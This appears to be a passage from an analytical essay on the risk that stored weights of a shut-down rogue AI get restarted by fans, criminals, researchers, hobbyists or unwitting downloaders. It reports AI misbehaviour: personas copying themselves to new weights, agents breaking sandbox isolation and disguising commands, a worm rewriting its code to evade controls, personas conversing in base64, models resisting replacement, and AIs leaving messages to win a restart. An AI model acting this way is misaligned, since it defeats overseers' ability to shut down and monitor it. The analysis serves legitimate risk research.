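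Some users built substitutes. OpenAI had left GPT-4o in its API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users were using the API to set up versions on their own computers, and training them with the original model. According to Damore (2026), in *999*, the organiser of one petition announced plans for emotionally attuned assistants that people could run locally. *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, came from someone who had developed an app that gave the model a permanent memory, and who wanted OpenAI to save the current version and eventually release it. This person evidently had some of the skills needed to run it.

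### Willing people without the weights

The campaign to bring back GPT-4o was a natural experiment. Many people wanted the model back, some of them badly, but none is known to have had its weights, and it did not return outside OpenAI's control. With enthusiasm, money and technical skill, people could build imitations of the model, but they could not reconstruct its weights.

The campaigners brought the model back once, in August 2025, by persuading the company that had the weights. So people who want a model restarted but have no copy can still matter if they can put pressure on someone who has one. In February 2026 the campaigners failed to persuade OpenAI and had nobody else to ask. If a thousand disks held copies of a shut-down AI, its supporters could approach up to a thousand holders, provided they could find them, and would need only one to agree.

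If the weights had leaked, money might not have stopped GPT-4o's supporters from running it. If it needed the same rented machines as Kimi K3, 30 days would have cost about $46,000, or less than $2 for each of the 23,930 people who signed the largest petition. One such installation could not have served them all at a comfortable speed, and many signers would not have paid anything. But a group of this size could afford to start a copy and keep it running for a while.

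The case is limited as evidence about a rogue AI. The campaigners were openly and lawfully asking a company for a product they had used and mostly considered safe, so their numbers don't show how many would have run leaked weights. They could also still use older versions of GPT-4o through the API, though Wu notes that OpenAI removed the one closest to the ChatGPT version on 17 February 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API entirely. After that, users who depend on it will have a stronger reason to look for the weights.

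### Why the Spiral Personas faded

Lopez saw the Spiral Personas become noticeably less active from August 2025. The removal of GPT-4o that month probably contributed, but paying users had the model back within days, so the removal cannot be the whole explanation.

A group of researchers who later experimented with copying one of these personas credit OpenAI with suppressing them in steps. The company trained its models not to support such characters, redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched GPT-4o off in ChatGPT. In the researchers' view, this worked because of three conditions:

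- OpenAI had full control over the weights and the hardware.
- It was willing to train its models specifically against these personas.
- Other developers did not actively offer the personas a refuge, or trained against them too.

The researchers argue that the suppression might have failed if any of these had been missing. OpenAI described its actions differently. It attributed the retirement to low use and improvements in newer models. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. These measures may have weakened the personas without being aimed at them.

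A stored copy in private hands would remove the first condition and leave the second of little use. Whoever held the weights of a rogue AI could run them on any suitable machine, and a developer's new training would not change a file saved earlier. Even for the Spiral Personas, Lopez expected suppression to be incomplete, because people could keep calling them up on open-weight models.

### Moving a persona to other weights

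The researchers wanted to know whether a persona could persist without the weights on which it first appeared. Pasting a saved prompt into another company's model often produces a disappointing imitation, as many users of GPT-4o discovered. Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a small set of examples, can change the weights so that the model takes on the character more easily.

They took a persona from Reddit that makes strong claims about its own identity and includes phrases for recalling it. To make a model suited to the persona, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations they had designed. They prompted the resulting model to act as the persona, and it planned how to copy itself with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude explained what fine-tuning could do and asked what a successor should preserve. It used the answers to write a specification covering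 the kinds of users to include, the topics, the essential behaviours, the vocabulary and the things to avoid.

Claude and the fine-tuned model then wrote 50 new conversations to this specification, with Claude playing the users and the fine-tuned model answering as the persona. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on these conversations alone. They also used the conversations to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

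To see whether the training had changed the weights, the researchers left out the persona's prompt, showed each model seven descriptions of what it might be, and asked how it would feel about being switched to each one, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The score was the model's rating of the persona's description minus its average rating of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, and the copy trained on the 50 conversations scored +1.38, higher than the +0.88 of the model that had directed the copying. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42. Each figure comes from four trials.

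In a second test, the original persona received 50 pairs of answers to the same questions, one its own and the other from a different model, and had to pick its own. A persona that could not tell the difference would be right about half the time.

| Source of the other answer | Times the persona picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| The same model with the same prompt (control) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| GPT-4o offspring with the persona's prompt | 29 of 50 (58%) |
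| Llama offspring with the persona's prompt | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| GPT-4o offspring without the prompt | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with the persona's prompt | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The researchers conclude that the copying worked, because the persona could not reliably tell itself from its copies on either model. Fifty pairs are too few to establish that. The persona gave 29 right answers out of 50 (58%) against the GPT-4o copy, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. A judge that could recognise itself 65% of the time would be indistinguishable from one that was guessing in roughly half of tests this small. The persona's lower score of 52% against the Llama copy doesn't show that the Llama copy was better, since the difference is only three answers.

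Other results in the table make the test harder to interpret. Without the prompt, the persona recognised the GPT-4o offspring as different almost every time, so fine-tuning alone had not made the offspring answer like the original. When an untrained GPT-4o received the prompt, the persona judged that model's answers more authentic than its own in 39 of 50 cases. The results also depended on the judge's instructions. With an earlier version, the persona preferred Llama's answers to its own 74% of the time, apparently because they were exaggerated, and the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against caricature. They do not report results for an untrained Llama with the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the 50 conversations added for Llama.

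The experiment makes it plausible that an AI can help design training that moves its character to other weights, and that this training can require little text. The researchers supplied a great deal, including a starting model they had shaped to suit the persona, a more capable helper and access to fine-tuning. A devoted user with a paid account and some patience could supply the helper and the fine-tuning access. An AI's character might then be recoverable from old conversations even after every stored copy of its original weights had been destroyed.

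Such a copy would have the original's manner but the new model's skills. If a rogue AI was dangerous because it was unusually good at hacking, transferring its persona to a weaker model would not restore that ability. A convincing substitute might even reduce the risk, since a person who missed the AI would have less reason to search for its weights. But many GPT-4o users would not have accepted a substitute. Lai found few who talked about moving their companion to another service, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

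### Would anyone do this for a dangerous AI?

People who miss a friendly chatbot would not necessarily revive a dangerous agent. Most GPT-4o campaigners signed petitions, cancelled subscriptions or wrote posts, and about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. Those who wanted the weights released argued that this was safe. The coalition of July 2026 based its case on OpenAI's August 2024 assessment, which rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. People who argue this way care about danger, and many would presumably not restart a rogue AI if they believed it had done serious harm.

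People attached to a rogue AI might not believe that it had done harm. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated its users emotionally, while other users credit the same model with getting them through depression. Those users would be weighing a stranger's allegation against their own experience. A rogue AI could have treated people very differently, stealing from some and spending months as a patient companion to others. The people it befriended would hear about the thefts from the governments and companies that had shut it down, and might well suspect them of exaggerating.

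Kindness in conversation would be poor evidence that the AI was safe to restart. *Persona Parasitology*, a forum post that applies ideas from the study of parasites to the Spiral Personas, argues that any one persona is only a symptom of a spreading pattern of text and behaviour. A persona could be sincerely gentle and still belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads. Similarly, an agent could be pleasant in conversation while taking harmful actions out of the user's sight, and the holder of a copy would have known only the conversation.

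The AI could also have persuaded the holder before the shutdown. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence people to oppose its retirement. Lopez suspects that GPT-4o inspired the campaign that brought it back, and expects future models to know that the tactic works. There is little evidence that GPT-4o intended this, since being forced to switch models would have angered many users anyway. But Lopez also found that moving a persona to another company's model was often the AI's own idea. An agent that expected a shutdown could similarly ask a trusted friend to keep a file and start it when things had calmed down.

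After the shutdown, the friend might begin to have doubts, and the AI could no longer answer them. Lopez describes people who broke off with their personas, most often after a lie that was too blatant. Others want the AI back for longer. Eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, supporters were still drafting new proposals to release its weights.

Almost everyone who has missed a chatbot would probably not restart a dangerous AI, but it takes only one person to do it. If one in ten thousand of GPT-4o's estimated 100,000 remaining daily users would restart a dangerous AI they were fond of, that would be ten people. At one in a million, there would most likely be none. Nobody has the data to tell which rate is closer to the truth, and anyone willing to restart the AI would still need a copy of it.

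## People who would restart a copy for profit

Someone who misses an AI wants that particular AI back, but a criminal who only wants money has no reason to restart a rogue AI if another model would earn as much. Anyone can download very capable models for free, so a stored copy is worth restarting for profit only if its holder could make more money with it than without it.

### The condition for a profitable restart

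A restart pays only if

*R* − *C* − *P* > *A*

Here *R* is the revenue the holder expects from the stored copy over some period, such as a month, and *C* is the cost of the computing power. *P* is the expected punishment, the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the holder would pay to avoid the penalty. *A* is what the holder would earn with the best alternative model, minus its computing cost and expected punishment. *A* is never below zero, because the holder can always do nothing.

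Only money that reaches the holder counts towards *R*. If the AI takes in $100,000 and keeps half, *R* is $50,000.

An AI can cover its operating costs and still fail this test. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers those costs: running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition could keep itself running, but a criminal deciding whether to restart it would also weigh possible punishment and what else they could earn.

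The size of the criminal market matters less than one might expect, for the same reason. In 2024 METR estimated how much criminal revenue was available to AI agents, which is relevant to whether rogue agents could support themselves at all. But a criminal with a free model could pursue the same revenue, so a bigger market raises both *R* and *A*.

### A worked example

Suppose a stored copy is as large as Kimi K3 and runs on 32 H100 graphics cards. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised price, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, 32 cards would cost about $88 an hour, or $63,000 for 30 days, compared with $46,000 at Hyperstack's price. Eight B300s, a newer card with much more memory, would cost about $62,000 for the same period at $10.85 an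 hour each, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Nobody has measured what a restarted rogue AI would earn, so the revenue in this example is assumed, as are the figures for punishment. Suppose a criminal scheme brings in $150,000 a month with either the best free model or the stored copy. The free model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI built on Kimi K3 and which should need about the same cards. Suppose also that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid prison, and that each month the police have a 1% chance of catching someone who uses the free model and a 5% chance of catching someone who runs the rogue AI, because governments are looking for it.

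| Over 30 days | Free model | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (assumed) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Computing cost | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Expected punishment (assumed) | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Left over | $77,000 | $37,000 |

The stored copy would make $37,000, but the free model would still be the better choice. The copy would be worth restarting only if it brought its holder more than $190,000, or 27% more than the free model. If the AI kept a quarter of its takings, it would have to take in about $253,000, or 69% more than the free model.

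The price of the cards doesn't affect this comparison as long as both models need the same cards. At the advertised price, each model would cost about $18,000 more, and the stored copy would still have to bring in $190,000.

But many criminals would not need 32 cards to themselves. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot AI's price for using the model over the internet as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A scheme that used a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens in a month, again an assumption, would cost $3,000. Moonshot AI could close a criminal's account, but other companies can offer the same public weights. No ordinary company would sell access to a known rogue AI, so the holder of a stored copy would have to rent the whole installation, and the copy would have to bring in more than $250,000.

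The cards may also be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 providers had no cards left to rent on demand. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

### How quickly free models catch up

A stored copy loses commercial value over time because its weights don't change while free models improve. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Raschka took Kimi's score on an index designed for comparing models over time and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

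Suppose thieves stole the best closed model on the day of its release, and it went rogue at once. At the recent pace, free models would match it three or four months later. If defenders took six months to shut it down, it would already be behind the free models when somebody restarted it.

An unreleased model would keep its lead over free models for longer. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the best free model is probably more than 93 days behind the best model in existence. Models with similar scores on a single index can also differ greatly in one skill, such as hacking.

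But free models are already useful to criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000. A criminal who can download a model that does this for free needs a good reason to work with an AI that governments are hunting.

### A rogue AI as a business partner

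Criminals generally want a tool that does what they tell it to, and a rogue AI has already escaped the control of one group of people. It might keep the money it made or spend it on more copies of itself, and the person who restarted it would have little chance of recovering the money in court.

Whether a developer can profit from a copy depends largely on who controls the copy's account. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs in practice to whoever has its secret key, and no bank checks the owner's identity. Qu and colleagues consider how an agent that copies itself might share its earnings with its developer. If every copy has its own wallet, the copies keep all their earnings. If they all use one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can take money out, and can also leave the copies without funds by emptying it. A compromise is for each copy to keep a private wallet and pay the developer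 part of its surplus once the balance passes a set level. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because they give people a reason to build such agents.

These arrangements work only while the agent sticks to them. An AI that evaded its makers could presumably also open a second wallet and under-report its earnings. The operator might reduce this risk by watching the agent closely, but that takes time and leaves more evidence of who is in charge.

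An agent that is good at stealing but bad at hiding could also expose its operator if the operator's name or payment details are on the server rental. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and an understanding of what adversaries would do, though newer models may be better at hiding. A rogue AI also has less reason than a loyal accomplice to protect the operator.

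There is also little evidence so far that agents can earn a steady income. Qu and colleagues cite a test on freelance jobs in which even leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, enough to rent 32 H100s for a little over two hours. Both results come from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Both also involve lawful work, and agents might earn more from crime.

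### Cases in which a restart would pay

A stored copy is worth restarting if it can do something lucrative that free models can't. In the example above, an AI that took in $400,000 a month would be a better choice than the free model even if it kept almost half of the money. Free models may take longer to catch up at such tasks than the overall gap suggests. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. If other developers do the same, free models could overtake a stored rogue AI in most respects but remain behind it at hacking.

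The stored copy may also lack safeguards, which would make it useful to criminals because developers train their models to refuse criminal requests. But criminals can also train the refusals out of a free model once they have its weights, so a copy without safeguards would save them at most the cost of that training.

The AI might also offer to pay whoever restarts it. It would have to make the offer before the shutdown, and it might be unable to keep its promise, because an agent started from the weights alone would not remember the deal or have the keys to its old wallets. The offer would be more convincing if the AI had paid part of the money in advance, or had left its notes and keys with the person holding the copy. But a holder with the keys could take the money and leave the AI switched off.

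Even an honest AI might not pay the operator enough. Suppose it covers its own computing costs after the first month and hands over 20% of its surplus. If it earns $150,000 a month and spends $63,000, the operator would receive $17,400 a month for taking a risk valued at $50,000. The deal makes sense only if the AI earns far more than this, or if the operator can start it once, leave no trail and collect the money from a safe distance.

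Loyal customers could make a stored copy profitable even if it had no special skill. Many GPT-4o users refused to accept a substitute, and someone with the weights of a similarly missed AI could sell access to it. At an assumed $20 a month, about 3,200 subscribers would cover the monthly rent of $63,000. The alternative model would earn little from these customers because they don't want it. Fans with no copy or technical knowledge could therefore fund a restart by a seller who doesn't care about the AI.

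### Old weights in a new scaffold

Old weights can also regain value when somebody finds a better way to use them. The best evidence comes from an experiment with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of security flaws, so administrators can stop them by fixing those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around a language model so that it could generate a separate approach for each target machine.

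The 2025 open-weight model was small enough to run on a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind. Without retraining it, Guan and colleagues put the model in a better scaffold, which divided the work into stages and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks.

They then ran 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers, starting with one agent each time and leaving it alone for seven days. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 computers and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. It produced up to seven generations of copies. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, which is slow for a worm and would give defenders time to respond.

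The network was an easy target because the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every computer, none of the computers had active defences, and each could reach all the others. Even under these conditions, only 44% of the attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, and the worm spread because its copies kept trying. The results show that a small, freely available model can sustain such a process, but not how far the worm would get in a well-defended company.

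Three of the computers had flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. When the worm could read published information about the flaws, it gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A model with year-old weights can evidently use new knowledge if the scaffold provides it. Guan and colleagues also cite research in which eight hours of computing on one H100, or the equivalent, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by more than 40%. At the October price, that much computing costs about $22.

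A new scaffold might make a stored copy useful to a criminal who had no use for it two years earlier. But the same scaffold would usually improve the free models of that year too, and they would be better to begin with. The stored copy would become the better choice only if its weights held an ability that nobody had brought out before and that newer free models still lacked.

#### What a person has to do after releasing a worm

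People launched the worm in this experiment, but it needed no further help. It ran its model on the graphics cards of computers it had taken over, so additional infections cost the person who launched it nothing. In the inequality, *C* falls almost to zero once the worm has spread. *P* may fall too, since the person can walk away after the launch and investigators may not be able to trace the launch to them.

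Someone releasing a worm for profit would find a small free model easier to run on stolen computers than a stored copy of a large rogue AI. Many companies have a machine with one suitable GPU, but few have the 16 or 32 that a model like Kimi K3 needs.

The worm's spread also doesn't show that it could make money. Guan and colleagues measured how many computers it took over, and did not try to profit from it. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the test machines, although it had not been instructed to improve itself. A criminal could therefore lose control of an agent built from an ordinary model, and would have even less reason to trust one with a history of escaping.

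### A scenario in which most rogue AIs earn money

In "Rogue Replication Timeline", the variant of *AI 2027* about self-replicating AIs, profit is the main reason rogue AIs exist. The first wave begins in mid-2026, when a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to copy itself. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 instances, of which 70% try to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

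Most of the money-makers pay into anonymous accounts that belong to the people or companies who deployed them, while the rest earn only to make more copies. The scenario gives two plausible reasons why money-makers have such a large share, which are that people give them starting money and that agents that concentrate on earning can afford to multiply faster. But many of these agents still follow human instructions, so by a stricter definition they would be criminal tools rather than rogue AIs.

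No such population had come to light by early December 2026, and nobody had reported even a small one that covered its costs from its own earnings. Renting one H100 for each of 100,000 instances would cost about $6.6 million a day, and somebody would probably have noticed. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against small numbers, because agents can share a loaded model or run on stolen machines, and a few dozen that quietly made money for their owners might escape notice.

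The percentages are the author's forecasts and are not based on a survey of real agents. The scenario still helps illustrate what profit-seekers would do with an old model once a better one became available. In the scenario, the US government uses a powerful fictional model called Agent-2 for cyberattacks in early 2027, and some of its instances rent computing power from cloud companies. An employee or the management at one of these companies realises what is running on the machines. Reporting it would probably mean losing the weights without compensation, so they copy the weights and sell access to them on the dark web.

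Within a month of Agent-2's deployment, anyone with enough computing power can get it, and it replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. Their owners have no reason to go back to the older weights, which earn less on the same machines. The seller profits because Agent-2 is still better than anything else a criminal can get. If a holder waited a year to sell the same file, buyers could probably download something better for free.

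## Researchers, hobbyists and people who do not know what they have

Someone who holds a stored copy may want to see it run even if they expect no money from it and feel nothing for the AI. Lopez, for example, has openly announced a plan to archive users' AI personas and perhaps run them together. The offer at the top of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* lets people who realise that their relationship with an AI is unhealthy, but still care about its persona, hand the persona to someone else. This may well be safer than leaving each of them alone with the files.

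Running the personas together is the riskier part. Lopez had already seen two of them exchange an encoding function and then hold the rest of their conversation in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Anyone can decode base64, but whoever hosts a community of personas has to keep reading their messages to each other, and a volunteer with dozens of them would soon fall behind. A company can cut off personas that run on its model, but someone who ran a community of them from stored weights would have to shut it down themselves.

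### Investigators

People investigating what went wrong would have the best reason to run a copy after a shutdown. Logs show what an agent did, but not what it would have done in another situation. According to The Decoder, METR argued after the break-in at Hugging Face that an investigation should cover whether the agent would have gone further under different circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause. Answering these questions with confidence would probably require running the model. The answers would also matter to other developers, who may be training their models in the same way.

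Investigators can still learn a lot without restarting anything. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts. They worked out how agents that were supposed to be isolated had found each other, and concluded that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. But the transcripts were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of those examined, agents had made some of their commands look like different ones. These changes were small, but a more thorough forgery would give investigators a stronger reason to run the model and watch it.

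Professional investigators would probably take more precautions than any other holder. They could start by only questioning the copy on an isolated machine, but without tools or anyone else to deal with, it would show them little about how it behaves as an agent. They could build a simulated network for it, but the model may notice the simulation and behave differently. A more realistic test would teach them more, but it would also bring them closer to restarting the copy.

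The July incident began as a contained test. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, but the agents got software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. Some agents, most of which OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks, looked for a way to cheat through that service and noticed traces of other agents in it. One set up a message board, and over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. An investigator might also add a shared software service to an otherwise isolated machine for convenience. OpenAI missed this weakness despite having far more staff and money for security than a university laboratory.

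However, investigators do not each need a copy. The three outsiders went to OpenAI, and a single guarded laboratory could similarly run experiments for everyone else. Investigators would lose some independence this way. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the outsiders' account, although they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

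### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Researchers already run models that they or their colleagues made harmful on purpose. They call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 33 of them. Six came from earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who trained ordinary models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

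Training of this kind can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured it in three models, each trained on one kind of advice. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the subject of its training. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time for the medical model, 27.3% for the sports model and 34.5% for the finance model.

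These experiments are the closest precedent for studying a captured rogue AI. They look safe mainly because the models are small and their bad answers are only text on a researcher's screen. The six models from Turner and colleagues have seven or eight billion parameters each. A rogue AI that had broken into servers would be more dangerous to study.

Sharing the weights of a model organism is good scientific practice because it lets other groups check the result. If researchers treated a rogue AI the same way, every group that asked for the weights would become a new holder. Researchers might be able to answer questions about a training method by studying a small model organism with the same fault instead of the rogue AI itself.

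### Archives of retired models

Between experiments, somebody has to keep the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers models in significant internal use as well as released ones. The company gives four reasons for keeping them:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model.
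- Researchers still have a lot to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have welfare, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also wants to be able to make past models available again, and it has kept one, Claude Opus 3, available since retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and others can apply for access through the API. The company chose this model partly because researchers find it interesting and many users love it. Nothing suggests that Opus 3 is dangerous, and Anthropic can watch how people use it and switch it off.

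The harder case is a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, sees considerable merit in Anthropic's policy, but imagines a future Claude that has been in use for some time before anyone discovers it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless because an outsider could steal them, or the AI or a related model could smuggle them out. The published commitment has no exception for such a model.

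A reader replied to Haggstrom that the company could keep such a model in an offline, heavily guarded facility, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for permanent deletion. This would preserve most of the scientific value, since the urgent questions come early. The date matters because security and funding tend to shrink after a few uneventful years, though whoever sets the date can also postpone it.

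Deleting the laboratory's copy ends the danger from those weights only if no other copies exist. If a thousand disks hold the same file, deletion removes the best-guarded copy and leaves investigators less able to prepare for a restart from one of the others. Haggstrom's argument is therefore strongest for a model that has never leaked, and much weaker for a rogue AI that has already spread.

Stored weights can also outlast the company that stored them. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts as long as the company does, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for others to take custody after that, until the weights are safe to release. Without such an arrangement, a bankrupt AI company's disks could pass to creditors or buyers who do not know what is on them.

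### Hobbyists

In April 2023 somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity, apparently to see what it would do. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes the project, called ChaosGPT. It used Auto-GPT, a new and free scaffold, and its other goals included global dominance and immortality. The user chose "continuous mode", in which the agent runs until it finishes its task. The user went ahead despite a warning, reported in Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

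ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It assigned some research to a second agent, which answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the second agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching. When Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

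ChaosGPT shows that at least one person was willing to give an agent terrible instructions, leave it unsupervised and publish a video of the result. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, so it was not a stored copy and OpenAI could have cut it off. The experiment was harmless because the model was weak, and the user's precautions contributed very little.

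Most hobbyists would probably be more careful with the weights of a known rogue AI. They might run it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one, with no internet connection. But hobbyists want to see the AI do something, and on an isolated machine it soon runs out of things to do. They might turn the connection on for a single web search and forget to turn it off, or let the AI work overnight on a computer where the browser is still signed in to their e-mail. Either mistake could turn the test into a restart without anyone deciding to release the AI.

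Many of them would lack the hardware to run a copy. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that, among public models that list their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. Interest in a model also fades quickly. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. A famous rogue AI might hold people's attention for longer, but a hobbyist may well move on to something newer after a month.

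Other hobbyists can compress a model and publish a smaller version that runs on less powerful hardware. They already do this with models whose safety training somebody has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind and that people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, making about 8,300 further versions. These versions remain available even if the original disappears. After a leak, the hobbyist who matters most may therefore be the one who makes the rogue AI small enough for others to run, perhaps without running it for long themselves.

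### Persuasion after a shutdown

A stored copy of an AI is not running, so it cannot persuade anyone to restart it. If the AI was capable, messages it left before the shutdown might still persuade a curious hobbyist to run it again, as might another system that is still running.

Leaving messages is easy. Some of the personas that Lopez studied wrote long manifestos explicitly to get their ideas into the training data of future models. In the July incident, agents set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had stopped running. Scheduling an e-mail for six months later would take no more skill. An AI could also put its appeal in the model card, the description that accompanies published weights. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found that popular models on Hugging Face had longer cards with more code examples. The cards may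 not be what made those models popular, but clear instructions would help a hobbyist get a copy running.

A message left in advance is still much less persuasive than a conversation. The AI had to write it without knowing who would read it or how the shutdown would go, so the message cannot address a reader's particular objections or later news about the AI. Investigators can read it too. A system that is still running could persuade people far more effectively, but then the defenders have not finished the shutdown.

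A copy started only to answer questions can persuade the person running it to let it do more. Opus 3 is a friendly example. Before retiring the model, Anthropic interviewed it, and it expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Staff suggested a blog, the model agreed, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The arrangement seems harmless, since employees review each essay and post it by hand, and the model has no direct access to the site. Still, a retired model gained a public outlet because of what it said in an interview. A hobbyist with a more manipulative model and no colleagues to review its request might agree to connect it to the internet.

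### Copies under another name

Some holders would take no precautions because they would not know they had anything dangerous. A person might download what looks like an ordinary assistant, unaware that somebody made it from a rogue AI's weights and renamed it.

Public repositories make this plausible. theCUBE Research counts 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. People constantly modify each other's models. An August report by Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. Hugging Face's March figure rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

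A derivative can be several steps removed from its source. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 documented descendants of one IBM model over five generations. Most downloads are of models closer to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models that people have modified in two or more rounds.

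Documentation often gets lost as models are passed on. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had no model card, and that cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. When a parent is listed, nobody checks that it is correct. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls most public models "effectively lost".

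Some developers also falsely claim to have trained models that clearly derive from public ones, according to Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Ghost in the Transformer*. In June 2024 people showed that Llama3-V was substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone who had installed Llama3-V before then was running somebody else's model without knowing it, though the consequences were trivial because the original was harmless.

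The danger of a rogue AI's weights would depend on whether they contained the harmful tendency and whether it had survived the modifications. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights, so a renamed derivative would still be mostly the original, though it would not necessarily behave the same way. A quick trial could also miss the harmful behavior. If a model misbehaved as often as the medical model organism, and its answers were independent, someone who asked it five questions would have about a 21% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Everyday questions might reveal even less. The holder could then give the assistant access to their e-mail and a command line, and so restart the rogue AI without meaning to.

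Most public models attract hardly any interest. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 models that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size, and only 66,909 (about 7%) had two or more likes. A renamed rogue AI would most likely go unnoticed.

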